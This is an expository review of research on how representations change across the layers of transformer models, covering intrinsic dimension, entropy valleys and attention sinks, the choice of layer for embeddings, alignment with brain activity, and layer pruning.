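In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically (at the median) 1.41 times as far away as its nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only 1.035 times as far. Two nearest neighbours at almost the same distance are therefore a sign of high dimension.

The best estimate of d is the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. The probability density of a ratio μ is d/μᵈ⁺¹, so the logarithm of the probability of N ratios is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln(r₂/r₁). It is highest where its derivative, N/d − Σ ln(r₂/r₁), is zero, which gives

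d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

For five points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20 and 1.30, the logarithms add up to about 0.729, so the estimate is 5 / 0.729, or about 6.9. Squaring every ratio doubles the logarithms and halves the estimate to about 3.4. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the estimate, because the number cancels out in each ratio.

The estimate depends on scale. Noise usually makes it too high at very short distances, because it scatters points in every direction, and the curvature of the cloud can distort it at long distances. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation at several scales and look for a range where the result is stable. They can increase the scale by discarding some of the points, so that the remaining neighbours are further apart, or by using Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN that can compare, for example, the distances to the 32nd and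 64th neighbours.

### Protein and image models

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to two families of transformers, ESM-2 and iGPT. ESM-2 learns to fill in masked amino acids in proteins. iGPT is autoregressive and reads an image as a sequence of pixels, each in one of 512 colours, predicting the next pixel. The researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens in an input, so each protein or image became one point.

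In ESM-2, the estimated dimension peaks in the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then drops to between 5 and 7 and stays there for more than half of the layers. At the end it rises back towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this rise to the masked objective, which requires the model to recover individual amino acids.

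The three iGPT models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, reach similar peaks of about 25, 28 and 32. But the estimate then falls only to about 22, at 30% to 40% of the depth. In the two larger models, it then rises to a second, lower peak near the end.

To measure how much each layer rearranges the points, Valeriani and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap, the share of a point's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, each layer replaced about half of the neighbours. In the low-dimensional layers of the two larger models, each layer replaced less than a tenth. iGPT changed more gradually, from about 30% new neighbours per layer to about 10%. In both families, the last layers rearranged the points again.

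A version of the same measure tests for shared meaning by calculating the fraction of a point's neighbours that have the same label as the point. For proteins, the researchers counted neighbours that were distant relatives, which have similar structures but very different amino-acid sequences. This overlap rose from almost zero at the input to about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers, then fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For iGPT, they used 90,000 photographs from 300 classes, so about 0.3% of neighbours would share a class by chance. In the largest model, the overlap peaked at 35% about 40% of the way through the layers, where the estimated dimension was lowest between its two peaks.

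Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short description and then rebuilds the input from it. On this view, the low-dimensional layers hold the short description, and the layers closer to the output restore the details.

### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a different relation between dimension and meaning in five autoregressive language models: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo and OPT. Each model has 32 layers, about 7 to 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and represented each passage by the vector at its last token, the only vector that can contain information about the whole passage. They estimated the dimension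 with Gride.

In four of the models, a region of high dimension begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, or from about 20% to 60% of the depth. In OPT it lies between layers 17 and 23. All five models have a second, usually smaller peak near the end. Even at the main peak, the estimated dimension is in the tens, far below 4,096.

Shuffling the words of the text collections before cutting them into passages kept the estimate low throughout the models. Shuffling doesn't change how often each word appears, so the peak must depend on how the words fit together. The test can't separate grammar from meaning, because shuffling destroys both.

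Cheng and colleagues then trained small nonlinear probes on every layer. In two tasks about the surface of the text, the probes had to predict how many tokens a sentence has and which word from a fixed list occurs in it. In three tasks about grammar or meaning, they had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses were in the wrong order. Accuracy on sentence length fell through the peak. Accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks generally reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak and then stayed about the same. In OPT, where the peak comes late, both changes also came later, which makes it less likely that they depend only on depth and are unrelated to the peak.

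They also asked whether one layer's arrangement of the passages predicts another's. Their measure, information imbalance, starts with each passage's nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up its rank among the passage's neighbours in layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

With 1,000 passages and an average rank of 5, Δ is 0.01, so A's nearest neighbours are nearly always close in B too. If A gives no information about B, the average rank is about 500 and Δ is about 1. Unlike CKA, Δ from A to B can differ from Δ from B to A. If layer A arranges objects by colour and shape and layer B by colour alone, A's nearest neighbours will usually be close in B because they share a colour, but B's nearest neighbours may have different shapes and so can be far apart in A.

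Passages that were nearest neighbours near the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer, so the models had rearranged them. Δ was consistently low between the peak layers of different models, which means that the neighbours in one model's peak layers predict those in another's. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest estimated dimensions, predicted those in the other models better than the reverse. But some layers outside the peaks also matched well across models, so a match doesn't require a high estimated dimension.

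Models with an earlier peak were also better at predicting the next token. The rank correlation was 0.65 between the start of the peak and the model's average surprisal, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual next token. The 15 data points come from only five models, each measured on three text collections, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would be. The height of the peak was less clearly related to prediction (−0.46, p = 0.09).

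### Is meaning at the peak or after it?

Valeriani and colleagues found the most abstract information after the first peak in dimension, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues associate the most abstract information with the peak itself, and say their results contradict the earlier study's preliminary test on language. They suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.

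A language model can follow the same pattern as the protein and image models, so the kind of data can't be the whole explanation. Valeriani and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B on sentences from film reviews. The estimated dimension had three peaks and two low points, and neighbours were most likely to share the same sentiment at the first low point, at 30% of the depth. The training objective doesn't explain the difference either, because ESM-2 is trained to predict masked tokens and iGPT to predict the next token, yet both have their best label overlap where the dimension is low.

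Pooling could matter more, because averaging over an input's tokens preserves what they have in common, such as the topic, and partly cancels out their differences. The last token's vector isn't averaged, and it also has to help predict one particular next word. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging in a convolutional network lowered the estimates but left the overall shape of the curve the same. However, they compared averages with the full set of activations, so their test doesn't show how averages differ from the last token of a language model.

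The two tests for meaning also differ, because Valeriani and colleagues looked at a point's neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained probes. Suppose a layer represents film reviews in 30 equally strong directions, and sentiment is one of them. A trained probe can use that direction alone to separate positive reviews from negative ones. But a review's nearest neighbours will mostly resemble it in topic, length and style, and their sentiment will be close to random. If later layers shrink the other directions, a review's neighbours will start to share its sentiment, even though a probe could already detect it in the earlier layer.

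Both results would then be correct. Abstract information would become readable during the peak and determine how the points are arranged once the dimension has fallen. The measurements fit this account fairly well. In ESM-2, label overlap rises during the peak and reaches its maximum afterwards, while in the language models, probe accuracy stays high after the peak. Neither study applied both kinds of pooling and both kinds of test to the same model and texts, which a proper test would require.

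Part of the dispute may also be about what counts as the peak. The low point in Llama 2 70B, at 30% of the depth, would fall within the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, though the comparison is rough because the models, texts and methods all differ.

### Entropy and the compression valley

The clouds in these studies contain one point per input. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, also examined the cloud formed by the tokens of a single text. They measured it with matrix-based entropy. If Z is a table with one row per token, the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of the cloud's main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy is

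H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy H is ln 4, or 1.39. If one direction has 99% and another has 1%, H is only 0.06. The effective number of directions is e^H, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second.

In Pythia, this entropy falls steeply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. Among the Pythia models they tested, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the valley is deeper in the larger ones. BERT's entropy stays high. Among five image models, they report a valley in AIM, which predicts image patches one after another. The supervised, masked and self-distilled models behaved differently from language models. They conclude that autoregressive training causes the valley and that the middle layers filter out unnecessary detail. They also link these layers to good performance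 when other programs use the vectors as input.

The valley is compatible with the mid-network peak in language models, because a model could give the tokens within each text similar vectors and still place different texts far apart. The opposite is also possible. For example, the tokens in a film review might all move towards one direction for "film", while those in a recipe move towards another. The entropy within each text would fall, but the vectors from many texts on different subjects would still spread over many directions.

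### One very long vector

A few months later, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the valley to a simpler cause, massive activations. These are extremely large values at a few positions in the residual stream, usually at the beginning-of-text marker, a special token placed before the first word. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the marker's vector became very long at about the same layer where the entropy dropped.

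The mathematics explains why this has to happen. Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If α is the fraction of R that lies along the marker's direction, that direction contains M + αR of the total M + R. The cloud's main direction contains at least as much as any other, so its share is

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

If a text has 100 ordinary tokens whose vectors have length 1, and a marker whose vector has length 100, then M is 10,000 and R is 100, so p₁ is at least 0.99. The entropy is then at most about 0.1, whereas 101 equally long vectors at right angles to each other would give 4.6. This drop can occur without any change in the ordinary tokens.

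This weakens the idea that the middle layers filter out detail. When one vector dominates, the entropy mostly reflects its length and contains little information about the rest of the text. A more informative test would calculate the entropy without the marker. The dominance of one vector might also explain why Skean and colleagues found that the drop in entropy appears mainly after a module's output is added to the residual stream. In the normalised copies that the modules receive, the marker's vector is not longer than the others.

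To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feedforward network of Llama 3 8B adds to the marker's vector. That vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, including Pythia 410M, the marker's vector grows at more than one layer, and the valley disappeared completely only when the researchers intervened at all of them.

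The same intervention removed the model's attention sinks. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little to do with the content. In these models, it is usually the marker. Because the marker's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Without a sink, it would be difficult for a head to add so little at a given position, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one.

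Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine these observations into three phases. In the first, which covers up to the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely and mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, attention sinks keep most heads from mixing much more, and the entropy is low. In the last layers, the vectors' lengths become more equal and attention turns to nearby tokens. The change in attention is easier to interpret than the change in entropy, because attention directly limits how much information moves between positions. The final turn to nearby tokens is hard to reconcile with Lad and colleagues' finding that such attention declines with depth.

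A later paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), reports that changing how a model normalises its vectors can suppress massive activations without removing attention sinks. It suggests that normalisation turns a vector with a few enormous entries into one that is almost the same for every text, and that models use this nearly constant vector to create sinks. So existing models may rely on massive activations for their sinks, but sinks can form in a transformer without them. This finding doesn't affect the mathematical link between a very long vector and low entropy.

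*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the representations less diverse. The valley's sharp start therefore probably marks the layer that creates the long vector, which is not necessarily where the model starts to process the text differently.

### What the estimates measure

For the other clouds, which have one point per input, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise in estimated dimension can't be a rise in true dimension. Almost all of a network's operations are Lipschitz, which means they never increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. A Lipschitz function can bend a line or shrink it to a point, but it can't turn a line into a surface, so the true dimension of the cloud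 can't rise from one layer to the next. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, so for transformers the result depends on that condition.

An even simpler objection applies to text. A model has a finite vocabulary, so all possible texts of finite length could be numbered one by one. Their representations at any layer could be numbered too, and a set of points that can be numbered has dimension zero. An estimate of 30 is therefore wrong if it is meant as the true dimension.

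Schulte and Rügamer also tested TwoNN and a related method on points from solid balls of known dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension increased. Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds and compare only the shapes of the curves, which works only if the error is consistent. But the curves rise in places where the true dimension can't increase.

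The proofs, however, concern vanishingly small distances, and a few thousand inputs never come that close together. A long thread wound into a ball is one-dimensional under a microscope, but measuring only the distances between neighbouring windings would suggest that it fills three dimensions. Similarly, a network could make its inputs vary in more directions at the scale of the gaps between them without increasing their true dimension. The rise in the curves may therefore reflect a real change in the representations, even though it is not a rise in intrinsic dimension.

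To find out what changes, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances in the formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers. If two neighbours move from distances of 10 and 11 to distances of 20 and 21, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the estimate roughly doubles. The vectors also get longer with depth, and the researchers think this is probably why the distances grow. But stretching the whole cloud evenly would leave the ratios unchanged, so the cloud must also change shape for the estimate to rise.

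Entropy is a better clue. Schulte and Rügamer calculated matrix-based entropy across many texts, after subtracting the average vector, and found that it rises and falls with the estimated dimension. They report a similar match in a standard vision transformer, two DINOv3 models and convolutional networks. They suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly the cloud's variance is spread across directions. The match is empirical, and they leave a mathematical explanation to future work.

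If they are right, the peak in language models marks the layers where texts differ from each other by similar amounts in many directions, and the fall after it means that fewer directions account for most of the differences. The effect of shuffling text would still hold, because the same method gave clearly different curves for ordinary and shuffled passages. The label overlaps, the probing results and the matches between models would also hold, because none of them uses a dimension estimate. They would still be associated with the peak, as long as "peak" refers to the shape of a measured curve.

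An intrinsic dimension of 5 to 7 in ESM-2 doesn't show that about six properties are enough to describe a protein, and similar values in two models don't show that their representations are equally complex. Valeriani and colleagues also propose using the low point of the intrinsic dimension curve to find the layer with the most abstract information when no labels are available. This could still work, because it requires only a reliable association between the low point and the label overlap. But the curve for Llama 2 70B has two low points, and without labels a researcher wouldn't know which to choose.

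## Which layer gives the most useful representation?

Programs that search or sort text often use a language model only to turn text into vectors, which a second, simpler program compares or classifies. Developers usually take these vectors from the last layer, but an earlier layer is often better because the last layer is specialized for the task the model was trained on.

A model's final layer is fitted to its training task and can lose information that other tasks need. If a film review breaks off after "a complete waste of", an autoregressive model's final vector at the last token is used to rank "time" above other words, and the reviewer's opinion matters only as far as it helps with that. Similarly, a supervised vision transformer that learned one label for all dogs can classify them without separating sitting dogs from running ones in its final layer. In the extreme case, called neural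 collapse, a classifier's last layer gives all inputs of a class nearly the same vector. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, mention this as a reason why last-layer features are hard to reuse for other tasks.

The residual stream probably still carries the reviewer's opinion to the last layer in some form. But the last layers also add large vectors, and a classifier trained on a few examples may not detect the opinion among them. A layer's usefulness therefore depends on how easily a simple program can extract the information.

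### Text embeddings

Skean and colleagues compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard test of vectors that represent whole texts. The tasks include classifying texts, clustering them by similarity and reranking search results. The models included the autoregressive transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the masked model BERT, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

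In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often around the middle. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement a little, since one of 24 layers would probably beat the last by chance. But chance probably doesn't explain a gain of 16 points, or why the best layers tend to be near the middle.

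A developer without labelled examples would need another way to choose the layer. In Pythia-410M, several measures that use no task labels correlated with task scores across layers. The correlation was strongest for DiME, which tests whether two altered copies of the same text have more similar vectors than copies of different texts. This is promising, but the model has only 24 layers and neighbouring layers are similar, so two unrelated quantities that both change smoothly with depth could also correlate strongly.

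### Choosing a layer and a module

Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 linear probes and looked inside the layers as well as between them. They recorded vectors at eight places in every layer:

- the normalised copies that the attention module and the feedforward network read (two places)
- the attention output, and the residual stream after adding it (two places)
- the feedforward network's expanded vector before its nonlinear function, the activation after that function, and the network's output (three places)
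- the residual stream at the end of the layer (one place)

Their baseline is a probe on the residual stream after the last layer, which is the usual choice. They defined the gain at any other place as the accuracy of a probe there minus the baseline's accuracy. They then calculated the largest gain from changing only the layer, only the module, or both.

Suppose the baseline is 60% accurate. The residual stream reaches at most 62% at any layer, and the best module in the last layer reaches 63%, but the feedforward activation reaches 67% three quarters of the way up. The layer gain is then 2 points, the module gain 3 and the joint gain 7. The joint gain can't be smaller than either of the others, because the joint search includes all of their options.

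Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 vision models on 18 image-classification datasets, which gives 270 model-dataset pairs. The models are supervised vision transformers, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. They also tested nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

| | Vision | Language |
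|---|---|---|
| Typical best location | feedforward activation in the last layer | normalised input to the feedforward network, at about 60% depth |
| More useful single change | module | layer (in eight of nine models) |
| Share of the joint gain from that fixed location | 42% | 86% |
| Share from the residual stream at its best layer | 32% | 39% |
| Share from the preferred module at its best layer | 78% | 99.8% |

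In vision, the feedforward activation was the best module in 65% of the combinations, and the residual stream in only 6%. The best layer varied, but it was most often the last. In language, the normalised input to the feedforward network was best in eight of the nine models. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for the other two families, so 60% is a compromise.

Changing both the depth and the module produced gains of up to about 10 percentage points in vision and 4 in language. At 60% depth, the normalised input improved the language models' average accuracy by 2.4 points, while the residual stream improved it by only about half a point. Moving to the middle of the model therefore adds little unless the module also changes. Without further training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 matched GritLM-7B, a larger model built for text embeddings, when its representations were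 taken from the better location.

The shares of 42% and 86% are measured against different standards, so they don't show that one location suits language models better than vision models. The vision share compares the fixed location with the best location for each model and dataset, while the language share compares it with the location that gives each model its best average over all 24 tasks. A fixed location will come closer to the second standard. The difference is smaller on individual tasks, where the fixed location beat the baseline in 64% of the vision combinations and 78% of the language ones. Odonnat and colleagues also chose both locations after seeing the results, so the shares could be lower for new models and tasks.

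The feedforward activation may work well in vision because it is wider than the residual stream and its nonlinear function creates combinations that a linear classifier couldn't compute for itself. In ViT-Base, the activation has 3,072 numbers and the residual stream has 768. The vector before the nonlinear function also has 3,072 numbers, but they are only linear combinations of those 768, so they give a linear classifier no new information. Even a random nonlinear expansion can help such a classifier, so one of the same width would be a good control for how much of the activation's success depends on what the model has learned.

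In language models, normalisation may help partly for numerical reasons. The researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text, and normalising the vectors first gives the tokens more equal weight, because longer vectors count more in a plain average. The researchers also describe putting the vision probes' inputs on a common scale, but they describe no such step for the language probes, which learned from only 8 to 16 examples per label. If scale is the main reason, the normalised vectors are easier to use but contain no more information about the text than the residual stream they come from.

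### When is a vision model's last layer best?

Skean and colleagues also probed five image models. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2, and MAE and BEiT, which both learn to fill in masked patches. Only AIM, which is autoregressive, did best in the middle. A later section discusses whether the training objective causes this difference. Two other studies from 2025 found useful intermediate layers in non-autoregressive models.

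In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive model with about 2 billion parameters to match images and videos with their captions. Its intermediate layers rivalled AIMv2 on language tasks, such as answering questions about a picture, and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, such as estimating depth. The best layer differed from task to task, and the researchers had to train the model further to make these features available at its output. This is a clear exception to the idea that only autoregressive models have better intermediate layers. However, Skean and colleagues tested whole-image classification, which is closer to what a contrastive objective prepares the last layer for. Matching a picture with the caption "a dog on a beach" doesn't require locating the dog's outline exactly.

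Uselis and Oh studied classification under distribution shift, where the test images differ systematically from the training images. One of their datasets, CelebA, contains photographs of faces in which some groups, such as blond men, are much rarer than others. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. Using only the original training images, they trained classifiers on features from different layers of a convolutional network. The classifier scored 56% with the last layer's features and 82% with an intermediate layer's.

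The gains for vision transformers were much smaller. When classifiers were trained on many of the shifted images, the best intermediate layer changed accuracy by +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points on three datasets. Without such images, it raised accuracy by at least 2 points on one set of noisy or blurred images and by about 1 point on a harder set. These results tend to favor intermediate layers, but the evidence is much weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks.

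To explain the advantage, Uselis and Oh measured how far a layer separates new images from the training images of the same group:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|

where D is the average squared distance between images. If the average squared distance is 10 among the training photographs of blond men and 15 between them and the test photographs, the sensitivity is 0.5. For rare groups, it was highest at the last layer before the output. But the ratio also rises if the training images move closer together while the test images stay where they are. The score therefore can't distinguish a layer that reacts strongly to new images from one that has memorised the training images and packed them tightly.

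Odonnat and colleagues tested two of the model types for which Skean and colleagues had found the last layer best, and their results suggest that the answer depends on the images. On one dataset of flower photographs, the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 classified 99.6% of images correctly from the usual location (the baseline), and the best location added only 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a dataset of simple drawings, the baseline was 59.6% and the best location added 8.4 points. Across the 18 datasets, the joint gain tended to be larger where the baseline's average error was higher (a rank correlation of 0.87). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99.6% accurate can gain at most 0.4 points.

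Two further experiments avoid comparing unrelated datasets. In the first, the researchers trained probes on ordinary small photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the joint gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. In the second, they probed ViT-Base before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers worked best on the images least like its original training data. Afterwards, accuracy on the same kind of images rose steadily towards the last layers. The change must have come from the additional training, because the architecture and the task stayed the same. This is good evidence that the last layer is best when the task resembles what the model has been trained to do.

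Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the tests. Skean and colleagues used only ImageNet, which is close to the training data of several of their models, so their result may not hold for unfamiliar images. The 2026 study partly supports their result, because the last layer was most often the best layer for vision, although its residual stream rarely gave the best representation.

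The study doesn't directly test the claim about contrastive models, because it includes no model trained like Perception Encoder and no spatial tasks. Its use of averaged patch vectors may also put the supervised vision transformers at a disadvantage, because their training objective uses only the CLS token's final state. Among the 307-million-parameter models, the supervised one had the largest average joint gain, at 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for the others. Odonnat and colleagues note that it was trained on the least data, but they regard the link between less data and a larger gain as observational. Repeating the comparison with the CLS token would show whether averaging the patches explains part of the difference in gains.

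### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings offer a way to compare layers without relying on a benchmark's tasks and labels. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. The researchers gave language models the words of the same stories, then fitted a linear regression from each layer's vectors to the activity in each voxel, allowing for the delay between hearing a word and the change in blood flow. The better the regression predicts the recorded activity, the higher the layer scores.

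In OPT-1.3B, the best layer for predicting brain activity was the 17th of 24, at about 70% of the depth. In Pythia-6.9B, it was the 13th of 32, at about 40%. In OPT, the tuned lens began to predict the next word much better from layer 17 onwards, just as the brain predictions started to get worse. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the models first build up a description of the text and then turn it into a prediction, and that the first phase makes them resemble the brain.

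Other studies mostly agree that the last layer isn't the best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and found that intermediate layers usually matched brain activity best in text models. The best layers ranged from relatively early ones in LLaMA models to those about three quarters of the way up in OPT models. There were exceptions outside text. In Whisper, a speech model, predictions from the encoder (the part that processes the sound) improved steadily with depth, while in video models predictions got worse from the early layers onwards. Because the studies use different recordings, models and scores, the reviewers treat the effect of depth as a qualitative pattern.

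This is fairly independent support for the embedding results. The recordings come from people listening to a story rather than sorting texts into categories, and the models were not trained on them. Comparing layers within one model also avoids a problem with comparing models of different sizes. According to the review, one study found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after it controlled for the length of their vectors. All layers of a model have vectors of the same length, so length can't explain why the middle layers do best.

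Cheng and Antonello found that the layers with the highest estimated intrinsic dimension also predicted brain activity best, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 across four models. They interpret high dimension as a sign of abstract, complex features. But it also gives a regression more directions of variation to use, so such a layer could score well without organising language as the brain does.

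The regression is also weak evidence about mechanism. If a brain region is more active whenever a story describes people talking, any layer that represents conversation will help predict that activity, whatever computation produced the representation. Blood flow changes slowly and each measurement combines responses to several words, so these recordings can't show whether the brain takes the same steps in the same order as the model. Cheng and Antonello themselves warn that similarity alone is a poor basis for conclusions about how the brain works.

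## How many layers can be removed, and which?

Researchers have deleted between a fifth and a half of the layers of some language models with little effect on their scores in multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Other abilities decline after far fewer deletions, and removing two or three layers can ruin a model's long mathematical reasoning. Which layers can be removed without much harm also depends on the ability being tested.

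### Three senses of redundancy

A layer may be redundant because it barely changes the representation, because the model works as well without it, or because a copy of another layer could replace it. These properties often go together, but none guarantees another. A layer might add a short vector that changes the answer by moving the right word from second place to first. Another might add a long vector that no later layer uses, so deleting it doesn't affect the output. If two layers each halve the strength of the same signal, deleting one doubles the signal that later layers receive, but replacing it with a copy of the other would work just as well.

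Layer pruning deletes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. Most pruning studies measure how much each layer changes the representation to guess which ones the model can do without. Testing whether one layer can replace another requires a different experiment, such as running the same layers twice.

### How much does a layer change?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measure the angle between the vector that enters layer l and the vector that enters layer l + n, both at the last token of a text:

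d = (1/π) · arccos(cos(h(l), h(l+n)))

This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, use a similar score for single layers, averaged over all tokens:

Block Influence = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

A low value means that the layer hardly turns the vector.

Both scores depend on the length of the vector that enters the layer, as well as on what the layer adds. If the incoming vector has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the result points 27 degrees away from the original, which gives a Block Influence of 0.11. If the incoming vector has length 100, the same addition turns it by only 3 degrees, and the Block Influence is about 0.001.

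The residual stream gets longer with depth, and Men and colleagues show why for a transformer with random starting weights. Each module takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so its output stays about the same size, while the stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. Late layers therefore become increasingly similar even before training. Men and colleagues proved this only for untrained models, but they found the same high similarity in the deep layers of trained ones.

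The small angle is still informative, because later modules also receive a normalised copy, in which a contribution of 5 out of 100 is small. But small contributions can add up. If ten layers each add 5 units in the same direction, perpendicular to a vector of length 100, together they turn it by 27 degrees. This is a good reason to measure the angle across a whole run of layers before deleting the run, as Gromov and colleagues do.

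### Pruning results from 2024

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they found the n consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance between input and output, deleted them and connected the layers on either side of the gap. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on web text.

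As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The most similar layers were usually deep ones, except for the last layer, which changed the representation a lot. Deleting the deepest layers before the last one worked about as well as deleting the most similar ones if the model was then healed, but worked badly without healing.

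On two other tests, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell as soon as any layers were removed. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, wherever they were in the model, without further training. The table gives scores before and after pruning. XSum tests how well a model summarises news articles.

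| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 25% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

Across 13 benchmarks, the pruned models kept 85% to 92% of their original average score. This average overstates how much ability they kept, because it includes tests on which the original model did no better than chance. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 33% on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, both before and after pruning.

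Pruning can also make a model much worse at predicting text without lowering its score on MMLU's four-option questions. Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with less precise weights. Its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8 to 41. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

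Deleting the last layer clearly harmed Llama 2 7B, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only that layer's attention module had almost no effect (7.65), while deleting only its feedforward network raised perplexity to 12.35. Men and colleagues think this network works as part of the output step.

### Long answers and reasoning

How much damage removing layers appears to cause can depend on how researchers score the test. They usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without having it write an answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared this method with having pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B write their answers. Removing middle and deep layers caused large losses when the models wrote their answers, but much smaller losses when they were scored by probabilities.

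Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025, *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They tested both on hard questions, including 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such models normally get more answers right when they can write more reasoning. Removing two or three layers took away most of this benefit in Qwen3-8B, and removing just one badly affected s1.1-7B.

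The results of removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B are less clear. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy on AIME collapses, but in the main experiment the model largely kept its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Deleting the layers of s1.1-7B one at a time showed that nearly all of them matter for AIME.

Many of the pruned models got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. When they chose which layers to remove by Block Influence, the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. In one example, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime number 17 and then kept repeating the same statement about its divisibility.

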